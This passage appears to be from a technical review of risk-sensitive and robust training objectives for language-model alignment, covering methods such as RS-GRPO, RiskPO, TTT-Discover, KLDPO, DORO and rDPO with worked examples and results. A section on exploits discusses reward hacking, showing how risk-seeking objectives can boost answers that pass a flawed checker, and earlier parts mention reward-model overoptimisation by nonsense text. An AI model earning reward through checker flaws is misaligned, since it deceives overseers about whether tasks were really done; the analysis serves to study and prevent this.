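In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) use this divergence in χPO, which changes one line of code in DPO. They prove that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting and present χPO as a form of pessimism. A pessimistic method treats an answer's reward as low if the data contain little information about it. The amount of data that χPO needs depends on how well the dataset covers the one good policy that the trained model has to match. A method without pessimism may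 need data on every policy that training could reach, since training could move toward any policy whose reward is overestimated.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the idea to Rényi divergences. This family has an order α, unrelated to the level in CVaR. It gives KL divergence as α approaches 1 and log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. For α above 1, the best policy within a fixed divergence no longer weights answers by exp(r/β). It gives an answer a weight proportional to

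(r − t)^(1/(α − 1)) if its reward r is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise.

At α = 2, the weight grows linearly with the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for tails that fall like exp(−x^θ) with any positive θ, including heavy tails, where θ is below 1.

In their first experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a small reward model and evaluated the results with a stronger reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the training scores to a power of up to 10 while preserving their signs and order. With the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising as the model moved away from the reference model, but the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the score from the stronger reward model usually rose and then levelled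 off.

This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of the Rényi penalties. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence never falls as α increases, so the Rényi penalties were at least as strong as the KL penalty. Raising scores to a power also changes their size. For example, a power of 8 turns a score of 2 into 256, which makes β = 1 a very weak penalty for high-scoring answers. KL runs with a larger β would show how much of the stability comes from the type of divergence.

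In their second experiment, with unaltered scores, they trained an attack model to find token sequences that a stronger reward model overrates, even if the text is nonsense. With the KL penalty, the target model's reward rose throughout, but the score from a separate reward model eventually declined. At α = 2 and 4, the two scores rose together and then flattened. The experiment shows that training can find high-scoring nonsense that the KL penalty fails to restrain. The KL run also had a heavier upper tail of rewards, but this doesn't show that the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' theorem hold, because the theorem concerns the tail under the reference model.

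A pessimistic penalty also holds back rare answers whose high reward is accurate. If the model solves a mathematics problem once in 1,000 attempts, the χ² penalty at β = 0.1 limits the probability of a correct solution to about 1%.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so a high reward is less likely to be a mistake. Researchers working on reasoning have therefore tried objectives that seek risk in the trained model's own rewards. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, maximise, for each question,

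(1/b) log E_π[exp(b r)],

and average the result over questions. Here b is 1/τ, the inverse of the temperature used for losses, so a larger b puts more weight on the highest rewards. (They write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

Their method, RS-GRPO, modifies GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage determines how strongly an update raises or lowers its probability. In the version of GRPO they start from, the advantage is the reward minus the group's average. RS-GRPO uses

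Aᵢ = (1/b) ( exp(b rᵢ) / average of exp(b rⱼ) − 1 ),

where the average is over the group.

The change matters when a model has converged on a mediocre answer. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 90% of the time, and a useless one (0) 9% of the time. The average reward is 0.55, so the mediocre answer has a small positive advantage. Because the model gives it so often, a standard update makes it more likely and both other answers less likely. At b = 8, the mediocre answer's advantage is negative, and the best answer becomes more likely.

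Jiang and colleagues prove that an ordinary update can reduce the probability of the best answer and that a large enough b prevents this. In a test with 100 possible actions, training started from an action with a reward of 0.6 and reached the best one, with a reward of 1, only when b was at least 4. A very large b slows learning, so they used b = 2 for their main language model runs.

They report pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. The table gives average percentages over six mathematics benchmarks.

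| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, RS-GRPO | pass@32, before training | pass@32, GRPO | pass@32, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4 | 21.3 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

The first two rows use the same training set, and the third uses a different one. RS-GRPO improves pass@32 by 3 to 5 points with no noticeable loss in pass@1. It isn't the best method for pass@32 alone. Two earlier methods designed for that measure reached 51.0 and 49.8 on the 7B model, but their pass@1 was about 2 points lower than RS-GRPO's.

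The gains come mainly from hard questions. On five of the benchmarks, 8% of questions went from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved under RS-GRPO, and 3% went the other way. RS-GRPO also occasionally missed a few questions that GRPO always got right. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it did better than GRPO but didn't surpass the untrained model when k was large, so it doesn't always extend what a model could already solve in many attempts.

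### Risk aversion across questions

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains from a method that concentrates on the worst results, which looks like the opposite attitude to risk. A single answer is only right or wrong, so the method groups questions into bundles of five and counts the correct answers in each bundle. The objective gives extra weight to the lowest 20% of bundle scores, ordinary weight to the middle 60%, and none to the highest 20%.

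A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RiskPO averaged 46.7% on six hard mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for DAPO, the next best method, and 40.4% for GRPO. On some benchmarks, the difference comes from very few questions. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so RiskPO's 6.7-point lead over DAPO there amounts to two more correct answers.

Ren and colleagues also tried a risk-seeking version that gave extra weight to the highest-scoring bundles. It led for the first 50 steps on the MATH benchmark but then improved only from 52% to 54%, while the risk-averse version reached 56%. They conclude that risk aversion is better for reasoning, which seems to contradict RS-GRPO.

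The results are compatible because the two methods apply risk at different levels. RS-GRPO seeks risk among answers to the same question, and then takes a plain average over questions. If a model solves a question with probability a, that question contributes

(1/b) log(1 + a(exp(b) − 1))

to the RS-GRPO objective. This curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. At b = 2, going from 0% to 10% accuracy adds 0.25, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.05. Plain accuracy would add 0.1 in both cases. A model that always solves one question and never solves another scores 0.5, but a model that solves each half the time scores 0.72. Seeking risk within a question therefore makes the objective averse to uneven accuracy across questions.

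The advantage formula also shows that RS-GRPO shifts weight towards harder questions. The total size of a question's update peaks at 50% accuracy with ordinary advantages, but at an accuracy of 1/(1 + exp(b/2)) with RS-GRPO's, which is 27% for b = 2 and 12% for b = 4. RiskPO targets hard questions more directly, since they tend to be in the lowest-scoring bundles. The risk-seeking version that Ren and colleagues rejected favours high-scoring bundles, which tend to contain easy questions, so its failure isn't evidence against RS-GRPO.

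RS-GRPO and RiskPO differ on questions that the model never solves. If every answer in the group is wrong, RS-GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. In RiskPO, the wrong answers share the low score of their bundle, so the update makes them less likely. Other answers become more likely as a result, but the update doesn't specifically favour the correct one.

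### Training for a single excellent answer

Some problems need only one good solution, however many attempts fail. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which trains a model on one such problem at a time, for example writing the fastest possible program for a graphics chip. The method maximises log E_π[exp(b r)]. It also stores earlier solutions and starts each new attempt from a promising one.

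When b was constant, large values made early training unstable, and small values gave too weak a signal later, when improvements were tiny. TTT-Discover therefore chooses b separately for each group of attempts that start from the same solution, so that the reweighted distribution over attempts has a fixed KL divergence from the original. The resulting weights maximise expected reward within a KL ball, whereas a robust objective uses the weights that minimise it. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, give the ball's radius as ln 2. With this radius, if one of 64 attempts beats the others and they all tie, it gets 31% of the weight, regardless of the size of its lead.

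The method used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and about $500 of computing per problem. In January 2026 it set a new record for the upper bound in a number theory problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, lowering it from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced the fastest program in a graphics chip competition. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered there, measuring the best running time in microseconds:

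| Training objective | Reuses earlier solutions | Best running time |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, b chosen for each group | Yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic, b = 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, b chosen for each group | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |

The best human entry took 1,371. With reuse, the entropic objective cut the time by 39% compared with training on the average reward, but it made almost no difference without reuse. These figures come from one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

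Favouring high rewards doesn't guarantee variety. Riaz and colleagues sorted TTT-Discover's correct solutions by type of algorithm. By the fifth round of training, the average variety across four mathematical problems had fallen to 0.65 bits, where 1 bit corresponds to an even split between two types. Riaz and colleagues attribute such losses to training on the average reward, but TTT-Discover doesn't use that objective. Their version trains five sets of weight adjustments and gives a bonus to attempts on which the five disagree. It kept the variety at about 1.42 bits and found better solutions to three of the four problems.

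### Exploits that look like discoveries

Reward hacking is earning a high reward through a flaw in the scoring. Risk-seeking objectives could encourage it, since a rare exploit can look just like a rare discovery. If a model can't solve a question but one of its 16 answers passes the checker through a flaw, that answer's advantage is 0.94 in ordinary training and 2.14 with RS-GRPO at b = 2. On a question that the model solves half the time, an exploit that passes the checker has an advantage of 0.5 in ordinary training and 0.38 with RS-GRPO. RS-GRPO therefore gives extra weight to exploits on hard questions, where they may be the only way to earn a reward.

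Neither Jiang and colleagues nor the main text of *Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports any measurement of reward hacking. TTT-Discover gives zero reward to solutions that fail its validity checks, which blocks the exploits its designers anticipated. Its mathematical records are also easy to verify, because anyone can recompute the bound from the published construction.

Outside experts who reviewed the other results raised milder concerns. The organisers of the graphics chip competition noted that the winning program stores some numbers at reduced precision. The rules allow this, but it could make calculations unstable in full-scale use. Eric Sun, who reviewed a method for cleaning up genetic data, warned that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insights. A direct test would be to put a known flaw in the checker and compare how soon the model exploits it under each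 objective.

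## Rare safety examples and wrong labels

A preference pair can have a high loss because the model hasn't learned something or because the label is wrong. Suppose annotators correctly prefer a refusal to dangerous advice, but the model gives that label a probability of only p = 0.1. On an ordinary prompt, the model gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.9, but the annotator clicked the wrong button, so the recorded label also has p = 0.1. Both pairs have a loss of 2.30, so a method that uses only the loss treats them the same way.

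### One loss with two causes

An example dataset has 89% ordinary pairs at p = 0.9, 1% rare safety pairs at p = 0.1, and 10% ordinary pairs with flipped labels, also at p = 0.1. KLDPO at τ = 1 weights each pair by 1/p, so the ordinary pairs contribute 0.89/0.9 = 0.989, the safety pairs 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and the flipped pairs 0.1/0.1 = 1. Their shares of the total weight are 47.3%, 4.8% and 47.9%. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 weights each pair by p, so the contributions are 0.801, 0.001 and 0.01, or 98.6%, 0.1% and 1.2% of the total.

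| Objective | Ordinary pairs | Safety pairs | Flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 47% | 4.8% | 48% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 98.6% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0% | 9% | 91% |

Risk aversion raises the safety pairs' share of the weight almost fivefold, but it also makes the flipped pairs outweigh the ordinary ones. Risk seeking almost eliminates both the flipped and the safety pairs. In every row, the flipped pairs have ten times the weight of the safety pairs because there are ten times as many of them in the data. Weighting pairs by any other function of the loss would not change this ratio.

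Real losses also vary within each kind of pair, which can give wrong labels even more weight. On an easy prompt, the model may rank the answers correctly with p = 0.99. If the label is flipped, the pair has p = 0.01, and KLDPO gives it ten times the weight of a safety pair. The most obvious labelling mistakes therefore get the most weight.

### When each attitude is the better bet

Moving weight to the high-loss pairs in this example increases the weight on ten pairs with flipped labels for every safety pair. As a rough guide, this is worthwhile only if learning a safety pair does more than ten times as much good as learning a flipped pair does harm. That could be true of advice on poisons, but probably not of a rare preference about tone.

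Flipped labels do limited harm, however, because correct labels on similar prompts outnumber them by almost nine to one. If the model can fit the ordinary and safety prompts separately, the shrinkage formula applies, and KLDPO at τ = 1 only lowers p on the ordinary prompts from about 0.9 to 0.75. The safety labels all agree, so their p approaches 1 under any of the exponential objectives if training lasts long enough. The choice of objective matters more when the same parameters must fit both kinds of prompt or when training stops early.

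Risk aversion is therefore the better choice when labels are reliable, for instance because experts checked them. Risk seeking is better when errors are common and the rare pairs matter little, or when the developer teaches safety in a separate stage. If the labels are noisy and the rare pairs matter, neither works well, and the developer needs better labels or more information about them.

### What high-loss pairs contain in practice

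In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained DPO models on random halves of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half. They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on only the easier half of UltraFeedback. All four gave better answers than the same models trained on the whole dataset, with win rates 9 to 16% higher on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions.

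Wrong labels don't seem to be the main reason. In a smaller dataset known for its quality, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest losses, and the model did no better. But reversing all these labels should help only if more than half were wrong, so many could still be wrong. Gao and colleagues think that the hardest pairs exceed the model's ability. As evidence, they report that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

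Discarding the hardest pairs is an extreme form of risk seeking. In the example above, keeping only the easiest 89% of pairs would remove every safety pair. AlpacaEval 2 would probably not reveal the damage, because it measures average quality on 805 general prompts.

Genuine disagreement also produces high losses. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B during DPO training on conflicting preferences. The reward gap grew on the majority's pairs, but on the minority's pairs it stayed negative and kept falling. A negative gap means p is below 0.5, as it usually is for a flipped label.

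Several methods give such pairs less weight. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which concerns image generators, suppresses labelling errors and minority tastes without distinguishing between them. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for minority cultures, but it gives a pair less weight the more a global reward model favours the answer that the minority annotator rejected. This limits the influence of outliers, but also of the preferences that make the culture distinctive. *PORT* (2026), which weights individual tokens, gives less weight to examples with a high noise rate or a large gradient. A safety pair that the model ranks badly usually has a large gradient, even if its label is certain.

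### Discarding the highest losses first

The best evidence on robust training with outliers comes from classifiers. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with CVaR and with a chi-squared ball on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. Both robust methods were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 1,000 worst-fitted of the 5,049 training examples over five rounds, and the robust methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training became only slightly less accurate, but both robust methods became much worse.

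Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), puts an ally before the opponent. In each batch, it discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses, then applies a robust objective to the rest. With CVaR, the objective is

minimum over P′ of CVaR of the loss under P′, where P = (1 − ε)P′ + εR.

P is the training distribution, and the ally chooses which part R to discard as outliers.

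The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the group the model classifies least accurately. CelebA contains face photographs, which the model classifies by hair colour, and CivilComments contains online comments, which it checks for toxicity.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

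CivilComments is the closest of these to a safety task. CVaR alone didn't help there, but adding DORO raised worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy from 92.0% to 90.5%. The confidence intervals for worst-group accuracy extend more than 2 points on either side and overlap slightly, so the gain is only suggestive. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to pick the settings and the model from each run, and none of the rules they tried for picking models without group labels worked well.

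In the example, the safety pairs and the flipped pairs have equal losses, so DORO with ε = 0.1 discards ten-elevenths of each group. If every flipped pair instead had p = 0.01, DORO would discard them all, and CVaR at α = 0.05 would then give the safety pairs 22% of the weight. If the safety pairs had the higher losses, DORO would discard them first.

Its guarantee is also weak for rare groups. For a group that supplies a fraction α of the clean data, Zhai and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most the larger of three times DORO's CVaR and

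(3s/α) √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where s² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. In the example, the safety pairs make up one-ninetieth of the clean data, so this expression equals 90s. But no group of that size can have an average loss above √90 × s, or about 9.5s, whatever the training method. The guarantee adds something only when outliers are less than about a ninth as common as the group.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO's algorithm because it has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds DORO's filter to a smoother robust objective, but the filter still removes the examples that fit worst.

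### Trusted answers

Information from outside the loss can break the tie. In DoRA, it comes from a set of trusted answers. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability c that an answer belongs to the trusted set. The ratio c/(1 − c), adjusted for the sizes of the sets, estimates how much more common such an answer is among trusted answers than among the others. Averaging a capped version of this ratio over an example's answers gives a factor h, and training minimises

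τ log E[exp(hℓ/τ)].

Apart from normalisation, each example's gradient now has the coefficient h exp(hℓ/τ). At τ = 1, a pair with a loss of 2.30 has a coefficient of 10 if h = 1, but only 0.13 if h = 0.1.

On Anthropic HH, adding DoRA to DPO raised the win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% for Llama 8B and from 74.8% to 75.4% for Mistral 7B. The Mistral gain is well within the reported variation of 1.6 points or more. On Mistral, DoRA lost 21.4% of comparisons and rDPO lost 20.0%, although Zhu and colleagues write that DoRA lost the fewest of all the methods.

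On HH, LIRE, a method that learns from four answers per prompt, had a win rate of 72.8%. Exponential weighting by loss alone lowered this to 65.0%, weighting by h alone raised it to 80.8%, and DoRA, which combines the two, raised it to 84.0%. The classifier therefore accounts for most of the gain. On a summarisation task, however, LIRE did best without any of these changes.

DoRA is not well suited to finding flipped labels. Zhu and colleagues trained the classifier on the dataset's own labels, counting preferred answers as trusted and rejected ones as untrusted, so every flipped pair gave it two wrong examples. The factor h also combines the scores of both answers. If the same classifier scores both answers and h weights the scores equally, swapping the label doesn't change h.

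A rare group that nobody has identified benefits only if its answers resemble the trusted ones. If the trusted set contains few refusals, the classifier may give refusals low scores, so the safety pairs would get less weight than under KLDPO.

### Several votes on each pair

DPO-PRO uses the share q of annotators who prefer answer 1. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, propose the method. The formulas and results below come from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, by the same researchers. The opponent can change only this share, within a chi-squared limit ρ. If the model favours answer 1, the worst case is

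q − √(ρ q(1 − q)),

or zero if that is higher. If the model favours answer 2, the opponent raises q by the same amount, up to 1.

A model that can fit each pair separately sets p to this worst-case share, or to 0.5 if the opponent can push the share past an even split. With ρ = 0.1, a 90% majority gives p = 0.81, and the model learns no preference from a majority below about 65%. A unanimous vote keeps its full effect because q(1 − q) is zero.

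Extra votes can therefore distinguish the two kinds of pair in the example. If ten people label each pair, one person's mistake results in 90% agreement, while a unanimous safety pair stays at 100%. But many datasets have only one label per pair, in which case DPO-PRO is identical to DPO and treats a flipped label as certain. Developers can also estimate q by asking a language model to judge the pair several times, although this won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

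In the main experiment, the researchers trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback after mixing reversed preferences into q. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones, and the table gives the win rates as percentages.

| Share reversed | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.2 | 40.3 |
| 30% | 36.2 | 38.8 | 35.2 | 33.5 |
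| 60% | 27.0 | 25.5 | 28.8 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO wins only when 60% of the labels are flipped, so that most of them are wrong. A response with a true preference share of 90% then appears to have a share of 42%, and every q lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With ρ = 0.1, a fully flexible model would learn nothing from these values, so DPO-PRO probably wins by staying close to the reference model. On reward-model scores, it also led without noise (32.6% against 29.8% for DPO), but not with 30% of the labels flipped.

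The second task was to write rules for choosing which participants in a maternal health programme should get calls from health workers. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35% without noise to 64% with 30% of preferences reversed, while DPO's fell from 55% to 45%. Robustness can't explain why noise would nearly double a method's win rate, so these figures are weak evidence that DPO-PRO is robust.

When a rare group of annotators has a different preference from the majority, DPO-PRO treats the group's votes as uncertainty. A 10% minority makes the model less confident in the majority's answer but never reverses the ranking. *RA-DPO* (2026), a method for detecting sexism, instead uses agreement between annotators to filter the preference data. It cites evidence that majority votes can marginalise minority views. Keeping only the pairs on which people agree carries the same risk.

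### A known error rate

The rDPO method needs only an estimate of the share ε of labels that are flipped. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss on each pair with

[ (1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the opposite label ] / (1 − 2ε).

If labels flip at random at the rate ε, this expression averages to the DPO loss on the true label. Let a be the loss on the true label and b the loss on the opposite one. The bracket is (1 − ε)a − εb with probability 1 − ε, and (1 − ε)b − εa with probability ε. The b terms cancel in the average, leaving (1 − 2ε)a.

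The rDPO correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the size of every pair's update, without identifying which pairs are flipped. When ε = 0.1, it adds 0.125, which in the example raises the size from 0.1 to 0.225 for ordinary pairs and from 0.9 to 1.025 for safety and flipped pairs. Under DPO, the ordinary and flipped pairs almost cancel, with total pulls of 0.089 and 0.090. Under rDPO, the totals are 0.200 and 0.103, so the ordinary pairs outweigh the flipped ones. The flipped pairs have ten times the total pull of the safety pairs under both methods.

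The added amount never shrinks, even when p is close to 1. A model that memorises individual pairs would therefore keep moving towards every recorded label, including the wrong ones, until training stops.

In a film-review task with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99 and DPO reached 0.88. DPO trained on clean data also reached 0.99. Chowdhury and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with the flip rate ε set to 0.1. rDPO improved the win rate over the initial model by 51%, and DPO improved it by 46%. In theory, noise multiplies the amount of data needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 when 10% of labels are flipped and 25 when 40% are.

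Using one error rate for everyone is dangerous for a rare, unidentified group. If 10% of annotators sincerely prefer the other answer and the developer sets ε = 0.1, rDPO treats all of their labels as mistakes and pushes p towards 1 for the majority's choice. If labels on safety prompts are wrong more often than other labels, an average rate corrects them too little.

Knowing who supplied each label can help more. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) simulated 100 annotators of small photographs, of whom 20 were always right and 80 chose labels at random. Giving less weight to annotators with high overall losses led to 82.5% accuracy, as good as removing the 80 by hand. But if the model followed the majority, annotators who consistently held a minority view would also have high losses, and this method would give them less weight too.

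### Named groups

Group robust preference optimization requires a group label on every pair. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the average loss of the worst-served group:

minimise over θ the maximum over groups g of E_g[−log p].

The algorithm multiplies each group's updates by a weight that grows in proportion to the exponential of the group's accumulated loss. It also adjusts for group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. The prompt includes the group's name, which lets the model answer each group differently.

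Groups can be topics as well as populations, so a developer could make the safety prompts a group. In the example, that group has an average loss of 2.30. The ordinary and flipped pairs together have an average loss of 0.33, because few of them are flipped, so the opponent chooses the safety group. Averaging within groups thus breaks the ten-to-one tie if the labels in the safety group are mostly right. If they are noisy, the group's loss stays high however well the model does, and the opponent keeps giving it weight.

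Ramesh and colleagues tested group weighting on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the small model Gemma-2B and a squared-error version of the loss. Compared with the same loss without group weights, the method improved the loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. Most of the weight went to two countries whose answers the model was already poor at ranking before preference training. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little benefit when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

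Jian and Yang combine groups with label errors by letting the opponent flip up to a fraction ρ_g of the labels in group g. If u is the reward gap in favour of the preferred answer, flipping its label raises the loss by exactly u, so the worst-case loss is

−log p + ρ_g max(u, 0).

For ρ_g below one half, the minimum is at p = 1 − ρ_g. A developer could set ρ_g to 1% for safety labels that experts have checked and 10% for the rest, which would limit p to 0.99 and 0.90, respectively.

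If a rare group isn't identified separately, its losses are averaged with those of a larger group, which hides them. If the developer in the example grouped pairs by country and the safety pairs were spread evenly across countries, the safety pairs would add only 0.023 to each country's average loss, while the flipped pairs would add 0.23.

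## Behaviours that the training data barely contain or lack

Loss weights, outlier filters and group labels all act on preference pairs that the developer has collected. If no pair shows a behaviour, these methods have nothing to act on. If one pair in 10,000 shows it, they can act only when a batch includes that pair.

### Zero times any weight is zero

The opponent in a KL ball can only reweight the kinds of pairs that the training distribution already contains, whatever the radius or τ, and CVaR's opponent has the same limit. A model could therefore have an enormous loss on a missing kind of pair without that loss affecting any of these objectives.

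Ganguly and Křetínský gave an example in which a disaster had zero probability. When they raised its loss from 50 to 1,000, EVaR (the worst expected loss over a KL ball) did not change, but a risk measure based on transport rose by 807.5. This is 85% of the 950 increase in loss, so the measure's worst-case distribution put an average of 85% of its probability on the disaster over that range.

The transport measure limits the opponent to a Wasserstein ball of radius ε. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where moving probability m over distance d takes effort m × d. The opponent can therefore move probability anywhere, including to outcomes missing from the data, as long as the total effort is at most ε.

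Suppose every training case has a loss of 0.1 and an unseen disaster lies at a distance of 10. With ε = 0.5, the opponent can move 0.5 / 10 = 5% of the probability to the disaster. If the disaster's loss is 5, the worst-case expected loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.345. If its loss is 50, the worst-case expected loss is about 2.6.

This ball has a dual formula much like the KL ball's:

worst case = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_P[ max over z′ of ( ℓ(z′) − λ d(z, z′) ) ] }.

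Here λ is the penalty per unit of distance. The formula replaces the loss on each observed case z with the highest value the opponent can reach from z when the penalty for the distance moved is subtracted from the loss. For a small ε, the result is the mean loss plus ε times the steepest rise in loss per unit of distance. In the example, 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.49 again gives 0.345.

According to Ganguly and Křetínský's theorem, an unseen disaster counts once ε exceeds its distance from the data. The example shows that it can count at a much smaller ε, because ε limits the average distance moved. It can also fail to count when ε exceeds its distance, if another outcome at the same distance has a higher loss, since the opponent would move the probability there instead. Which unseen outcomes matter therefore depends on how the developer chooses to measure distance. There is a fairly natural way to do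 this for a robot's position, but not for two pieces of text.

### WDPO as a penalty on sensitivity

WDPO is the Wasserstein version of robust DPO that Xu and colleagues proposed alongside KLDPO. Searching all possible texts for the worst one isn't feasible, so they rely on an approximation:

robust loss ≈ average loss + ρ √( average of ‖∇_z ℓ‖² ).

The gradient ∇_z ℓ measures how quickly the loss changes when the pair z changes slightly. WDPO therefore penalises a model whose loss is sensitive to small changes in the text. The approximation holds when the distance squares each move and the radius ρ shrinks like 1/√n as the number of pairs n grows.

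Text consists of discrete tokens, so the loss can't be differentiated with respect to it. Xu and colleagues instead take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They also replace the square root of the average squared gradient with the squared gradient of each pair, because an average over the few pairs on each processor was too noisy. They justify this by noting that √x is less than x when x is above 1. If the average squared gradient is below 1, the replacement is smaller than the original penalty and no longer gives an upper bound.

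Changing the embeddings alters the prompt and the answers but never the label, which is an odd way to address the shifts in preference that the method is meant to handle.

WDPO still did well in the experiments. In the GPT-2 test with shifted emotions, its reward stayed level while DPO's fell. On the leaderboard, it raised the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 0.48 to 0.52 for the 1B Llama model and from 0.55 to 0.62 for the 3B model. Scores on the other five benchmarks changed by at most 0.02. Each WDPO training step needs two gradient computations, and Xu and colleagues did not have the resources to train the 8B model this way.

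None of these tests involved a behaviour missing from the training data, and the penalty probably has little effect on such behaviour. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on and around every training pair but jumps to 5 at a distance of 1. The gradient is zero at every training pair, so the penalty is zero. The exact Wasserstein ball, however, includes the jump. With squared distances, the opponent can move a probability of ρ² that far, which adds 4.9ρ² to the loss. For 10,000 pairs and ρ = 0.01, this is only about 0.0005, while a steady slope of 1 would add 0.01. The penalty is an approximation that drops terms of order 1/n, including those from jumps to unfamiliar texts.

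Smoothing can even favour the wrong response. Annotators would prefer clear instructions when a user asks how to kill a frozen computer process, and a refusal when a user asks for help killing a person. If the data contain only the first request and the second has similar embeddings, WDPO extends the preference for instructions to the second.

The penalty is more likely to help with rewordings of familiar requests, which can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to defeat the models' safeguards. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10⁻¹² to the original and 0.0015 to the worst rewording. But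 a rewording replaces whole tokens, which is a larger change than the gradient describes, and the WDPO experiments didn't test any rewordings.

### Rare pairs in small batches

If one pair in 10,000 shows a behaviour, the chance that a random batch of 64 contains it is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6%. The behaviour appears in about one batch in 156, and the opponent cannot act on it in the others.

KLDPO can't fully make up for a rare pair's absence from most batches by giving it more weight when it does appear. Suppose that batches hold 64 pairs, the rare pair's loss is 5 and every other loss is 0.1. At τ = 1, the opponent gives the rare pair 68% of the weight in its batch. That averages 0.43% over all batches, whereas an opponent that reweighted the whole dataset at once would give it 1.3%. Lowering τ to 0.1 doesn't solve the problem, because the average over batches can't exceed 0.64%, the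 share of batches that contain the pair, while the opponent with the whole dataset would put almost all the weight on it. At this batch size, no pair's average weight can be more than 64 times its frequency.

The estimated loss is also too low on average, because the logarithm curves downwards and the average of several logarithms is therefore below the logarithm of their average. In the earlier case, the loss is 5 with probability 1 in 100 and 0.1 otherwise, so the entropic risk at τ = 1 is 0.95. In batches of 64, 53% contain no bad case and give an estimate of 0.1. The others usually give more than 1.2, but the average over all batches is 0.71.

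Dr. DPO has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so its batch estimates are too high on average, and so small batches bring both methods closer to ordinary DPO. A running average of the exponentials over many batches would reduce the bias, but it would also include losses from earlier versions of the model.

### What the exponential constant means

Collecting more data helps, but the amount can be enormous. Xu and colleagues' bound on KLDPO's squared estimation error contains the factor

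√( exp(L/τ_min) / n ),

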